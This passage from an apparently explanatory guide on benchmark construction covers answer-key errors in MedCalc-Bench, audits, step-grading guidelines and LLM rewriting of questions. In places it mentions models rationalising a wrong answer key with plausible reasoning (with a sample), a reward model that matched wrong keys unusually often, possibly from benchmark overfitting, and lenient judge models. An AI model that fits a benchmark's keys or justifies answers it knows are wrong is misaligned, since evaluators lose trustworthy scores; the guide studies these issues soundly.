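A second person should check the answer rule by writing their own version from the English question, not by reading the first one. A reader may well approve "weight × dose × volume ÷ mass" without noticing that it lacks the factor of 60 needed to give the pump rate in mL per hour, whereas someone writing the rule afresh will probably remember it. A program can then run both versions on all 2,376 possible dobutamine and dopamine questions, and any difference exposes a mistake in one of them. Software that tracks units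 would also catch the missing 60, because the result would be in mL per minute. Neither check works if both authors learned the same wrong formula, so the builder should also try each rule on a worked example from a textbook.

Answer rules are riskiest when each question has its own rule. In text-to-SQL benchmarks, which test whether a model can turn a question into a database query, the answer key depends on a separate reference query for each question. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports that experts found annotation errors in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of Spider 2.0-Snow, two widely used text-to-SQL benchmarks. CorpusQA's model-written queries carry the same risk.

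Some facts go out of date much faster than others. WebQSP's key to "Who is the president of Peru now?" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that outdated keys tend to lower the scores of newer models more, because newer models more often give the current answer. A newer model can therefore score lower than an older one even when its answers are more accurate.

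### How MedCalc-Bench made its keys

Khandekar, Jin and colleagues (2024) took care over the answer keys for *MEDCALC-BENCH*, but the keys still had errors, which two later audits explained. The benchmark tests whether language models can do the calculations for which doctors use online calculators, such as estimating kidney function or the risk of a stroke. It covers 55 calculators listed as popular on MDCalc, a website many clinicians use. Of these, 36 use an equation and 19 add up points for criteria such as age or high blood pressure. Each calculator is in effect a template in which the question stays the same, a patient's notes fill the slot, and a Python script is the answer rule.

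Khandekar and colleagues started with more than 180,000 public patient notes, many from published case reports. GPT-3.5 picked out the notes that suited each calculator, and GPT-4 extracted the values the calculator needed. Medical professionals then verified and corrected those values. This produced usable notes for 34 calculators. For the other 21, the team either filled note templates with random values or had clinicians write notes around values chosen in advance.

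The scripts then computed the keys and wrote a worked solution for each. The finished test had 1,047 questions, with at most 20 per calculator. For most equations, the scoring program accepts any answer within 5% of the key, while points and dates must match exactly. The best model in 2024, GPT-4, scored 50.9%, and Khandekar and colleagues concluded that no model was ready for clinical use.

### The audit by Ye and colleagues

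In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025, revised 2026), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues audited the original release in three phases, using automated checks to decide where physicians should focus.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first checked each key against the question, the extracted values and a description of the scoring logic. It was told to flag a key only if it could point to a clinically meaningful mistake. It judged every question five times, and a flag counted only if at least four runs agreed. This produced 279 suspect keys (26.6%) across 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician reviewed seven of them and agreed with the model on all seven.

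In the next phase, the same model worked out the answers from scratch. It saw only the patient's note and the question, so the old key could not influence it. It could search the web, run code, or reply that the note lacked the information needed. For 887 of the 1,047 questions, its five runs agreed closely enough for Ye and colleagues to accept the result as a new key. The new key differed from the original by more than 5% for 220 questions, and for another 66 it was that no answer could be computed. Together, these 286 questions make up 27.3% of the test.

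Finally, three physicians worked out the answers to 50 of the 286 disputed questions, usually without seeing either key. Their answers matched the original key on 10 questions (20%) and the recomputed key on 37 (74%).

Ye and colleagues picked these 50 questions from those where the two keys disagreed most, so the 20% doesn't apply to all MedCalc-Bench keys. The two keys match on 601 of the 887 questions and differ on 286. If all the matching keys are right and the 50 questions are typical of the 286, about three-quarters of the original keys were correct, compared with about 92% of the recomputed ones.

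Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the original keys are likely wrong or impossible to compute. "At least" seems slightly too strong, because the physicians agreed with the original key in a fifth of the disputed cases, which would lower the figure to about 22%. But the estimate leaves out the 160 questions on which the model's runs gave no consistent answer, and keys to hard questions are probably wrong more often. Only one physician reviewed each disputed case, and physicians make mistakes. A range from a fifth to a third seems about right.

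The wrong keys were of three types. Some came from faulty extraction. One question asked for a patient's anion gap, a measure of acid in the blood, corrected for the protein albumin. The patient had severe acidosis, and the uncorrected gap was 136 − 101 − 5 = 30, which is very high. GPT-4 had apparently mistaken the haemoglobin level, 17.1 g/dL, for albumin. The correction came to 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −32.75, which made the key 30 − 32.75 = −2.75. No living person has an albumin level of 17.1 g/dL, and the note doesn't give the real one, so the right key is that the corrected gap cannot be computed.

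Other errors came from the scripts. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how conscious a patient is, counted one value twice, so its total was too high.

In the remaining type, the question did not suit the patient. For example, one question asked for a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low, at 33 mg/dL. The script applied the formula anyway and produced 139.392.

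### Why checking the extracted values did not protect the answers

The medical professionals were there to catch mistakes like the albumin one, but they missed it. People who compare thousands of values with long notes will miss some errors. A program that checks each value against a plausible range would have flagged 17.1. Such a program takes almost no effort to run, so it makes sense to run it before the human check.

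In the blood-sugar case, GPT-4 correctly copied the glucose of 33 and the sodium of 141 from the note, so the reviewers had no copying error to find. The mistake came earlier, when the team matched the note to a calculator that did not apply to the patient.

The scripts ran after the human check, so they needed a separate check. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, compared all 55 scripts in the benchmark's repository with the original medical sources, wrote tests for each, and found more than 20 errors. One script swapped two digits of a molecular weight, and another multiplied where it should have divided. A few of the corrections are updates, such as replacing an older liver formula with its 2020s successor, but most fix mistakes.

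The most telling error is in the script for the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds up points for chronic illnesses. Because of a misspelling, "liver_diease", the script gave no points for liver disease to any patient. Clinicians had written the notes for this calculator around values chosen in advance, so extraction could not introduce errors, but every patient with liver disease still got the wrong key.

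A builder can expose this kind of bug by changing one input, here from no liver disease to severe liver disease, and seeing whether the answer changes. This test can be automated for every input of every answer rule. Values at the edges of each range also need testing. For example, the script that Khandekar and colleagues print for a bleeding score adds four points if the blood urea nitrogen is at least 28 but below 70, and six if it is above 70, so a patient at exactly 70 gets none.

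Reviewers also approved answer keys that relied on missing information. If a note did not mention a yes-or-no criterion, such as a history of fainting, the script counted it as absent. A reviewer who sees "not mentioned" beside a note that doesn't mention fainting will rightly approve it, but the key then depends on a fact nobody knows. The rule is defensible because doctors often make the same assumption, but the question should state the rule. Otherwise the scoring program will mark down a model that asks for the missing fact.

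Many questions also had more than one defensible answer. Some notes follow a patient over several weeks, and the question does not specify whether to use the values at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Khandekar and colleagues told GPT-4 to use the first day, but acknowledge that this day is sometimes hard to identify. The answer can also depend on which guideline is used. To compare opioid doses, doctors convert them to an equivalent amount of morphine. For a patient on 70 mg of methadone a day, the older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gives 70 × 12 = 840 mg, while the current guidance gives 70 × 4.7 = 329 mg. Ye and colleagues found that some US states still publish the older figures.

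The notes with random values also had problems. Khandekar and colleagues print an example in which a patient takes 30 mg of fentanyl, a very strong opioid, inside the cheek once a day. Fentanyl tablets of this kind contain less than 1 mg. The code that produces the notes is meant to store fentanyl doses in micrograms, so a model that uses the printed dose could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Checking the extracted values against the note would not find this error, because the program wrote both together.

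An expert can check for all these errors by answering the finished question from the beginning, without seeing the key or the extracted values. The physicians in the audit and the experts who reviewed EngTrace did this. For MedCalc-Bench, it would have meant working through 55 cases, one per calculator, which is much less work than reviewing a thousand notes. But if the one patient for the Charlson index had a healthy liver, the misspelling would have gone unnoticed, so the automated tests of the scripts would still have been necessary.

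### What the wrong keys did to scores and training

In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four leading models on the 887 questions with recomputed keys and marked the same answers against both the original and the new keys. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original keys, and 16 to 23 points higher against the new ones.

A model whose answers matched every recomputed key would have matched only 601 of the 887 original keys, or 68%, and the original scores were already close to that limit. Anyone who saw several strong models score just below 70% might have concluded that medical calculation was still too hard for them, when errors in the keys were limiting their scores.

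The size of the correction is less certain than its direction. The new keys come mainly from one language model, and other models may share some of its misreadings, which would make their corrected scores too high. Running the model five times does not remove a mistake it makes every time. The 887 questions are also the ones its runs agreed on, so they are probably easier than the rest.

Wrong keys do further damage when developers train on them. MedCalc-Bench came with about 10,000 training questions whose keys its builders had made in much the same way. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each answer that matched the key. Both copies saw the same 4,593 questions in the same order, but one was trained with the original keys and the other with recomputed ones.

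Before training, both copies of the model agreed with the physicians on 28% of the 50 disputed cases. Afterwards, the copy trained on the original keys agreed on 38.4% and the copy trained on the new keys on 51.9%. Training on the original keys therefore improved agreement, but by less than half as much as training on the new keys.

The gap of 13.5 points overstates the general effect because these 50 cases are the ones where the two sets of keys differ most. The gap was 8.7 points on all 887 test questions, but these were marked with the recomputed keys, which favours the model trained on them. Training on the recomputed keys helped in every comparison, but on three other medical tests, two of them later corrected versions of MedCalc-Bench, the gap averaged only about one point.

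### Keys that go out of date

A key that is right when the program computes it can also become wrong before a model answers the question. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) describes a system built at IBM that generates questions for AI agents that search the web. The system picks something from Wikidata, such as a mountain, a city or a company, looks up its figures, and runs them through a template that calculates, for example, a population density or the boiling point of water at a certain altitude. A language model then writes clues that describe the place or company without naming it, so an agent has to identify it, find the figures and do the calculation.

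Before accepting a question, DrBencher reruns the calculation to confirm the key, checks that the name does not appear in the question, and discards the question if it seems ambiguous. Expert annotators then reviewed the 354 remaining questions. The first author settled the final verdicts, and only 268 questions (76%) were valid.

| Cause of error | Questions |
|---|---|
| Outdated or wrong database entry | 30 |
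| Clues that fit more than one thing | 24 |
| False statement added by the language model | 19 |
| Wrong thing identified | 9 |
| Fact about one thing attributed to another | 4 |

Outdated or wrong entries account for 30 of the 86 errors (35%), and without them 84% of the questions would have been valid. Of the 30, 22 were in the financial questions, because companies report new figures every quarter. The built-in check could not catch these errors because it reruns the same code on the same stored figures, however old they are, and so confirms only that the program is consistent.

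The count of outdated entries is probably the most reliable number in the table. When two annotators judged the same question, they disagreed about a quarter of the time, but mostly over whether a clue was ambiguous or a statement was false. Checking whether a company's revenue figure is current is much easier.

Lee and colleagues suggest rerunning the calculation with freshly retrieved values, which would catch a stale key just before a test. This would not help with a copy of the questions downloaded six months earlier, so the questions themselves have to include the date. For example, "What was the company's revenue per employee in the 2025 financial year?" will have the same answer in 2030, unless the company restates its accounts.

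### How wrong keys can reverse a ranking

Wrong keys would matter less if they lowered every model's score by the same amount. Let *a* be a model's accuracy on questions with correct keys, *e* the share of questions with wrong keys, and *g* the rate at which the model's answer matches a wrong key. Then

> measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + *ge*

When some answer keys are wrong, a model's score includes both credit for correct answers and credit for giving the same wrong answers as the keys. Suppose that 20% of the keys are wrong. Model A gets 90% of the correctly keyed questions right and matches 5% of the wrong keys, so it scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 73%. Model B gets only 80% of the correctly keyed questions right but matches 60% of the wrong keys, so it scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 76%, three points higher than Model A despite being the worse model.

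When *g* is the same for both models, the second parts cancel out and the order is safe. This is what the correction by Yuan and colleagues assumes. When *g* differs, the order reverses once

> *e* > Δ*a* ÷ (Δ*a* + Δ*g*)

where Δ*a* is the better model's true lead and Δ*g* is how much more often the worse model matches wrong keys. For models A and B, this is 0.10 ÷ 0.65, or about 15%. A small lead is much more fragile. If the better model is ahead by one point and Δ*g* is 0.4, wrong keys in just 2.4% of the questions are enough.

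Differences of that size do occur. In benchmarks where a model has to pick the best of several responses, Land and Bikel measured how often each model agreed with the keys they had identified as wrong. One model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed 78% of the time, against 38% for similar models. It may have seen the keys in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks. The results don't show which, but in either case the wrong keys raised its score.

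Training on keys from a flawed script should have a similar effect, because the model learns to reproduce the script's mistakes. This may already have happened with MedCalc-Bench. The highest published score in Krohn-Grimberghe's survey is 74%, from a model trained on the original keys and tested on the original test. Even if all 160 unresolved keys were right, a model that matched every recomputed key would score only about 73%. The trained model must therefore have matched some of the disputed original keys. Some of those were probably correct, but the model seems unlikely to have matched only the correct ones.

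Close rankings are now common. In word sense disambiguation, the task of working out which meaning of a word a sentence uses, the leading systems are within a point of one another, so a few percent of wrong keys can decide the order (*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, 2026). *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing questions that an automatic audit had flagged changed the leaderboard rankings in tests on five benchmarks for AI agents.

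Models' answers can help find wrong keys. On a normal question, stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones. If the key is wrong, stronger models match it less often, because more of them give the right answer. Land and Bikel tested 114 models on about 21,000 questions and ranked the questions by how clearly they showed this reversed pattern. Of the 200 most suspicious keys, a language model working from several models' opinions judged 95% to be wrong. Simply ranking the questions by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key did nearly as well, at 91.5%.

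For a template benchmark, the builder can apply the simpler method to whole templates. If five strong models all answer 14.8 where the key is 0.2, and also agree on answers that differ from the key on the template's other 49 questions, the pharmacist should check the answer rule before anyone reports a score. The models shouldn't decide whether the rule is wrong, because they can all make the same mistake. Their agreement with a key doesn't prove that it is right, either. If the pharmacist and all five models rely on the same outdated dosing guideline, the scores won't reveal the error, and someone will have to look up the current guideline.

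## Writing chain-of-thought guidelines and grading with them

A correct answer key is enough to score final answers, but it can't show whether a model reached 14.8 mL per hour by a sound method. To judge that, the builder needs a chain-of-thought guideline, such as the pharmacist's four steps for the pump-rate template. Builders use these guidelines for four different jobs, and a text that suits one job can cause problems in another.

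| Use | Gain | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Steering the model that writes questions | The questions require the intended steps | Hints leak into the wording |
| Producing reference reasoning | Every question gets a worked solution at almost no cost | A wrong key gets a convincing justification |
| Grading a tested model's steps | The grader can catch wrong methods behind right answers | The grader rejects valid alternatives or makes its own mistakes |
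| Serving as an example in the prompt | The model sees what kind of solution the test wants | The example gives away the method |

*D-SCoRE* (Zhou, Li and Liang, 2025) uses no templates and relies heavily on written instructions to steer a language model. The instructions tell the model to turn a passage into questions, answers and reasoning, with a set mix of questions that the text answers directly and questions that need inference. A second model then keeps, deletes or relabels each question. An 8-billion-parameter model can produce six questions with reasoning from a short passage in 90 seconds. But models do both the writing and the checking, so a mistake they share will probably go unnoticed.

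If the firm asked a model to draft new templates and showed it the four steps, the model might leak hints into the questions. It might add "remember that the dose is per minute", for example, which gives away part of what the question tests. It is safer to tell the model what a question should require, such as converting between units of time, without showing it a solution.

### Three guidelines for one template

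For grading, the pharmacist could write this, with a program filling in the numbers for each question:

> A solution may use any order of steps and any consistent units. It should:
> 1. multiply the dose by the patient's weight (6 micrograms per kg per minute × 82 kg);
> 2. convert minutes to hours exactly once;
> 3. use the bag's concentration (500 mg in 250 mL) in units that match the dose;
> 4. round only at the end, to 14.8 mL per hour.
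>
> Common mistakes are leaving out the conversion to hours (which gives 0.2), treating milligrams as micrograms (14,760), and rounding the rate per minute before converting it (12).

A stricter version might look more rigorous:

> The solution must state the hourly dose, 29,520 micrograms. Mark it incorrect if any step is missing or out of order.

This rejects correct work. A nurse could divide 492 micrograms per minute by 2,000 micrograms per mL to get 0.246 mL per minute, then multiply by 60 to get 14.76 mL per hour, without ever calculating 29,520. Someone who works in milligrams would fail too. The grade would partly measure how closely a model follows the pharmacist's steps.

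The third version gives away the method:

> Multiply the weight by the dose and by 60, then divide by the number of micrograms in each mL.

This is fine as a basis for reference reasoning. But if it is included in the tested model's prompt, the question becomes an arithmetic exercise, because the model no longer has to identify that the units differ.

Some published grading formats allow other methods. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) has a judge model mark suggested steps, pitfalls and bonus approaches as separate items. In *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), judges see a reference solution only in a second round of grading, and may still accept a different valid route. Before using a guideline, the pharmacist can ask two colleagues to solve the question in their own way. If a correct solution from either colleague would fail under the guideline, the guideline is too strict.

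### MedCalc-Bench's written explanations

The scripts that computed MedCalc-Bench's answer keys also generated its reference reasoning by inserting each patient's values into fixed text. For calculators that add up points, the solution includes a running total. This stage doesn't use a language model, so the reasoning can't contain steps that a model made up.

The text can still disagree with the calculation, as in the bleeding-score script that Khandekar and colleagues publish. If a woman's haemoglobin is below 10 g/dL, the script outputs text for adding three points but adds six. If the score was zero before this step, one line of the solution would show 0 + 3 = 3, and the next line would start from 6.

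Six is the correct number of points, so the final answer is right and a check of the answer key would miss the error. But a grader who followed the written steps would mark down a model for correctly adding six. A program can catch this kind of error by checking that every sum in the generated solutions is correct and that each line starts from the previous total.

### Reasoning written to fit an answer

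When a language model writes the reference reasoning, builders often give it the answer key so that the solution ends in the right place. If the key is wrong, the model may find a way to justify it. Suppose the pharmacist forgot the 60, so the key is 0.2. The model could write:

> The patient needs 82 × 6 = 492 micrograms per minute. The bag contains 2,000 micrograms per mL. 492 ÷ 2,000 = 0.246, so the pump rate is 0.2 mL per hour.

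All the arithmetic is correct, and the only error is the final unit, which should be mL per minute. A reviewer who checks the solution line by line may well accept it, because the mistake is a missing step and the written steps look fine.

Researchers recognised this problem before current language models existed. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) distinguished *reasoning*, in which a model explains and then answers, from *rationalization*, in which it explains an answer it already has. *LIREx* (2020) studied explanations of whether one sentence follows from another. A generator given the label tended to produce spurious explanations that matched it, and removing the label largely solved the problem.

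Newer models sometimes don't justify a wrong answer when given one. *Understand the Implication* (Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to explain indirect replies to yes-or-no questions, such as answering "Can you make a cake?" with "Can birds fly?" When given the wrong interpretation, the model mostly produced explanations for the right one, so a linguist had to write 50 templates for the wrong reasoning. This is mildly encouraging, but the model could probably interpret those replies correctly. It would be more likely to justify a wrong key that it couldn't easily check, such as one based on an outdated conversion factor.

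The workaround also meant the right and wrong reasoning came from different sources, so a model could learn to tell them apart by style. A builder who tests a grader on right and wrong solutions should produce both the same way.

Judge models can also be too lenient about missing steps. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a proof that reached a conclusion without citing the rule it needed. A formal checker rejected the step, but the judge models accepted it, apparently because they filled in the missing rule themselves. In two example cases from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compared a judge model's marks with those of experts, the judge identified the student's key error but still gave too high a mark. *VERIFY* (2025) also found that judge models overrate reasoning, and suggests that this may be because a stated answer makes the reasoning seem more complete. That explanation is unconfirmed, but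 hiding the final answer while a judge grades the steps is easy.

The best remedy, as with answer keys, is to have a second pharmacist solve the question before seeing the key or the reasoning. If the answers differ, the two pharmacists settle the key first and then write new reasoning. For 40 templates, this takes about 40 short calculations.

A model that writes reference reasoning can follow the same procedure. It solves the question several times without seeing the answer key, and the builder keeps only the solutions whose answers match the key. If none match, the builder should send the question to the pharmacist, because showing the model the key and asking again would bring back the original problem.

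### What one worked example did for GPT-4

In 2024, Khandekar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on MedCalc-Bench with three kinds of prompt. It scored 20.8% when asked for the answer alone and 37.9% when asked to reason step by step. Adding one worked example from the same calculator raised the score to 50.9%.

Most of the last gain came from GPT-4 using the right method more often. Khandekar and colleagues had GPT-4 classify each wrong solution by its earliest mistake, and a manual check of 200 classifications found 89% correct. The share of all questions on which GPT-4 used the wrong formula or rules fell from 35% to 20%. The share with arithmetic errors rose from 8% to 16%, as some solutions that would previously have used the wrong formula or rules now got far enough to fail at the calculation. The rise therefore doesn't mean that the example made GPT-4 worse at arithmetic.

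How much a worked example reveals depends on the calculator. For an equation, the example shows the whole formula, and GPT-4 gained 25 points on the equations for laboratory tests. For a points-based score, the example shows only the points that apply to one patient. If that patient's haemoglobin is normal, it doesn't show how many points a low value is worth. GPT-4 gained only 6 points on risk scores, which have 11.5 inputs on average, but 25 on diagnostic scores, which have about half as many.

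The increase from 37.9% to 50.9% shows that lack of knowledge was lowering GPT-4's score, but not that the example improved its reasoning. Both scores also depend on the original answer keys, many of which were wrong.

Krohn-Grimberghe argues that the standard test doesn't separate remembering a formula from using it. Doctors use a calculator for these tasks, so he proposes *open-book prompting*, which gives the model the full formula or scoring table. That seems right for software with the formulas built in. The closed-book score is more realistic for a chatbot that has to answer without reference material, and a builder can report both scores.

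In the firm's benchmark, an example from the same template would reveal even more, because only its slot values would differ from the test question's. An example from another template would show the model how to set out a solution without giving it the method.

### Grading formula, extraction and arithmetic separately

*From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used MedCalc-Bench to test whether right answers came from right methods. Wang and colleagues removed 108 faulty or outdated questions, which left 940. A judge model then graded the formula, the values taken from the patient's notes, the arithmetic and the final answer separately. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all four checks. They report that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 62.7% to 43.6%.

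One of their cases shows how final-answer scoring can miss errors in a calculation. The question asked for a patient's sodium level, corrected for high blood sugar. The correct calculation was 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2. A model wrote 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4, which has the wrong coefficient and leaves out the subtraction. MedCalc-Bench accepted the answer because it was within 5% of the key. That tolerance allows an error of almost 7 units, while the correction itself is only about 10.

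Final-answer scoring therefore accepts some wrong methods, but the 19-point drop is a poor estimate of how many. Wang and colleagues give the 62.7% only in their abstract and don't explain how they scored it. They also describe a much narrower tolerance, as little as ±0.005, which could account for some of the drop. It is unclear how strictly the judge applied this tolerance, because its printed instructions allow answers rounded to the nearest whole number.

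The judge also made mistakes. On a sample of 46 questions, it agreed with experts on 90% of formulas, 78% of extractions, 88% of calculations and 98% of final answers. The experts agreed with each other on only 85% of formulas and extractions, so some disagreement was unavoidable.

When a solution must pass four steps, a grader's false rejections add up. A judge that wrongly fails 5% of correct steps, with independent mistakes, will reject 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of fully correct solutions. A lenient judge has the opposite effect, and the agreement figures don't show which kind of mistake was more common. Some of the reference values were probably also wrong. Ye and colleagues later disputed 27% of the original keys, while Wang and colleagues had removed only 10% of the questions.

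A cleaner comparison would score the same solutions twice with the same tolerance, first on the final answer alone and then with the steps included. People could then read every solution that had a right final answer but failed a step, since either the solution contains a hidden error or the grader made a mistake.

The evidence that a worked example helps is stronger, because Wang and colleagues measured the benefit with the same questions and grading method. One example raised GPT-4o's score from 43.6% to about 57%, so it improved whole solutions as well as final answers.

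Their grading instructions also show how hard it is to allow for alternatives. If the reference lists several versions of a formula, such as one for men and one for women, the instructions require the judge to accept any of them. Read literally, this would let a model use the men's formula for a woman. A guideline that lists alternatives should state when each one applies.

Builders can also catch many wrong methods without grading the steps, by choosing values for which those methods give wrong answers. The two sodium formulas give the same answer when the blood sugar is 300, because both add 4.8, so no tolerance could distinguish them. The builder can program the common mistakes alongside the answer rule and reject any draw in which a mistake would give an answer within the tolerance. In the dobutamine question, the three listed mistakes give 0.2, 12 and 14,760, so checking the final answer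 is enough to catch all of them.

The tolerance also needs testing. Wang and colleagues found about 45 questions with negative answers for which MedCalc-Bench had stored the upper and lower limits in reverse order, so even a perfect answer failed.

### A scoring standard for reference reasoning

Reference reasoning needs its own review, since a solution can be bad even when the answer key is right. *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a usable standard. To prepare training data for a Chinese medical model, 160 physicians reviewed multiple-choice questions with written reasoning. They first judged whether the answer was correct and sufficient, then scored the reasoning on five dimensions. The last column applies these dimensions to the pump-rate question.

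| Dimension | Scale | What a good pump-rate solution does |
|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 0–2 | Uses the right formula and values |
| Reasoning structure | 0–1 | Shows the change from minutes to hours |
| Information sufficiency | 0–1 | States the bag's concentration and any assumptions |
| Terminology and language | 0–2 | Names the units correctly |
| Clinical usefulness | 0–2 | Warns against confusing milligrams with micrograms |

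Reviewers rewrite any reasoning that does not get full marks. If the labelled answer is wrong, more than one option is correct, or the question is invalid, they discard the question and record why. A batch passes only if at least 95% of its items meet the standard.

The discard rule is the most valuable part for a benchmark builder. Without it, a reviewer who found the reasoning unconvincing might revise it until it supported a wrong answer key. In a template benchmark, the whole template has to go back to its author, not just the one question. Requiring full marks on every dimension also prevents a well-written explanation from passing despite poor medical content, which could happen if reviewers added up the scores.

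Ding and colleagues started with 362,130 questions and kept 311,088, of which about 81% needed no edits. For reasoning structure and for completeness, about 94% of solutions scored 1, the top mark in their published standard, and only about 5% or 6% scored lower. They nevertheless describe both criteria as bottlenecks because about 94% of solutions scored 1.

The high pass rate may partly reflect haste. At least two clinicians approved every retained question, so physicians averaged about 3,900 approvals each in two months, or roughly 90 per working day. That leaves about five minutes per approval if they did nothing else. Reviewers also tend to defer to an answer already in front of them. A model attempted each question up to five times, and the 6.4% it never answered correctly went to an expert panel. This is a useful safeguard, but it wouldn't catch a wrong answer key that the model agreed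 with.

### Training on reasoning from the same guidelines

Benchmark builders sometimes release reference reasoning as training data. Khandekar and colleagues did so for MedCalc-Bench's training questions, generating the reasoning with the same scripts they used for the test questions. Training on this data raised the MedCalc-Bench score of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 10.8% to 49.2%, and that of Llama-2-7B from 1.5% to 45.8%. Both final scores were close to GPT-4's when it was given a worked example.

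Some of this gain is real knowledge, because the explanations contain the formulas. But they also show the models how to lay out an answer, which procedure the builder chose for each calculator, and which conventions the test follows, such as treating an illness that the notes don't mention as absent. Llama-2-7B scored 1.5% before training, which suggests that it could hardly produce a usable answer, so learning the format may account for much of its improvement. The training data covered only 40 of the 55 calculators. Separate scores for the other 15 would help show how much of the gain carried over to unfamiliar procedures, but Khandekar and colleagues report only the overall result.

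Sravanthi and colleagues report that training on reasoning improved accuracy by about 11 points over training on labels alone, and by about 16% on related language tasks that were not in the training data. It can also hurt performance. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) examined 100 cases in which models trained on reasoning failed and models trained only on labels succeeded, and attributed 75 of them to incorrect reasoning.

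The firm can test for a memorised procedure by changing what a question asks for. After training a model on pump-rate solutions, it could give the model the same patient and bag and ask how long the bag will last. The answer is 250 ÷ 14.76, or about 17 hours. A model that has learned only the four steps may stop at the pump rate, 14.8.

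## Revising questions with a language model

Using a language model to revise questions can undo much of the careful work behind the answer rules and guidelines. Benchmark builders use these models for at least five jobs, and a prompt such as "improve this question" combines them all. It is safer to give each job its own prompt and check.

| Job | What must stay fixed | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
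| Paraphrasing | Every value, unit and condition, and the quantity the question asks for | A program matches numbers and units; a second model reads the values back out of the new text, and the answer rule recomputes the key |
| Making a question harder | The correct answer, and the skill the benchmark claims to test | Another model solves the new version without seeing the key; an expert reads the ones it gets wrong |
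| Writing wrong options | Exactly one right option | A program compares numerical options with the key; a model judges each text option separately |
| Correcting answers | The answer rule, until its author has looked at it | A program runs the old and proposed rules on all slot values and lists the differences |
| Filtering | The mix of topics and the share of hard questions | The builder compares rejected and accepted questions, and an expert reads a sample of the rejected ones |

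Matching numbers costs almost nothing, but it misses some bad errors. "A 6 kg patient needs dobutamine at 82 micrograms per kilogram per minute" contains the same numbers as the original question. Reading the values back catches this swap, because the answer rule then receives a weight of 6 and a dose of 82. (For this template the two happen to multiply to the same result, so the program should compare the values as well as the final answer.)

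The easiest way to protect the values is to have the model rewrite the template before the program fills the slots. The model then sees a marker such as {weight} instead of a number, so it cannot change the number. Five wordings for each of the firm's 40 templates make 200 texts, few enough for the pharmacist to read in full, instead of 2,000 separately revised questions. However, the questions will be less varied, and a bad wording that the pharmacist misses will affect ten questions instead of one.

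### How often a rewrite changes the question

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' scores change when the surface form of a question changes. To check that the altered questions still had the same answers, they had GPT-5 compare 2,400 of them with the originals. It found only five failures (0.2%).

That figure is of little use for judging rewriting by language models, because the changes came from a program that inserted typos, deleted common words, and merged or split words. The failures occurred where a change affected a critical word, for example by splitting "greater than" or deleting an "of" between two quantities.

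The 0.2% failure rate may be too low even for typos. Three experts labelled a smaller sample of the same kinds of question, and the judge agreed with them 94% of the time. If the judge flagged almost nothing in that sample either, most of the 6% on which they disagreed must be questions that the experts flagged and the judge passed. Romanou and colleagues report the judge's failure rate but not the experts'.

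They did test paraphrases by a language model, GPT-4o, but with a different measure. Three experts rated the quality of each paraphrase from 1 to 5, and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. GPT-4o also rated the paraphrases, and its score matched the experts' rounded average 83% of the time. The ratings are good evidence that the paraphrases were generally close to the originals, but weaker evidence that the original answers were still correct, since a paraphrase that drops "per kilogram" can be excellent in every other respect. Because so few ratings were low, the 83% agreement also doesn't show whether GPT-4o would detect a bad paraphrase of its own.

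Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* In their benchmark, models write programs for classic problems, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points match. A fast method is known for two colours but not for three. To find out whether models notice such differences when the textbook wording is gone, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro disguise each problem in a new setting. It rewrote each problem until four other models had all failed to solve it, up to a limit of ten rounds.

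Every rewrite had to pass several checks. A program ran the reference solution on the examples in the new text and compared the outputs. Other programs looked for missing limits and for names that would give the problem away. A model outside the panel had to solve the new version. Finally, a verifier from a different company scored the text for clarity, completeness, faithfulness and naturalness. A rewrite needed a minimum score on each, and a high score could not make up for a failed program check.

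Three students with programming contest experience then compared 480 accepted rewrites with the originals. By majority vote, they judged 20 (4.2%) unfaithful, meaning that the rewrite changed the task or contained an error. They were told to mark a rewrite as unfaithful when in doubt, which pushes the rate up, but also not to solve the problems, so they may have missed subtle changes. Given the sample size, the true rate of such judgements could plausibly be about 3% to 6%.

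The rates of 0.2% and 4.2% therefore measure different things. The first comes from a model's check for mechanical damage to single words, and the second from people's review of complete rewrites that had already passed every automatic check. The second is the better guide for a builder who plans to have a model rewrite questions heavily. Light paraphrasing probably does less damage, but neither paper measures how much.

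Sayeedi and colleagues removed the 20 unfaithful rewrites. But the students had read no more than 480 of the benchmark's 2,114 problem statements, so more than 1,600 rewrites remained unreviewed. If 4.2% of those are also unfaithful, the benchmark still contains about 70 unfaithful rewrites.

The 20 removals should also have led to more removals. The statements form chains in which each round of rewriting builds on the last, so a limit dropped in round two will probably still be missing in round five. When a reviewer finds a bad rewrite, the builder should check the whole chain, just as they should check a template that produces a bad question.

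### Harder questions and wrong options

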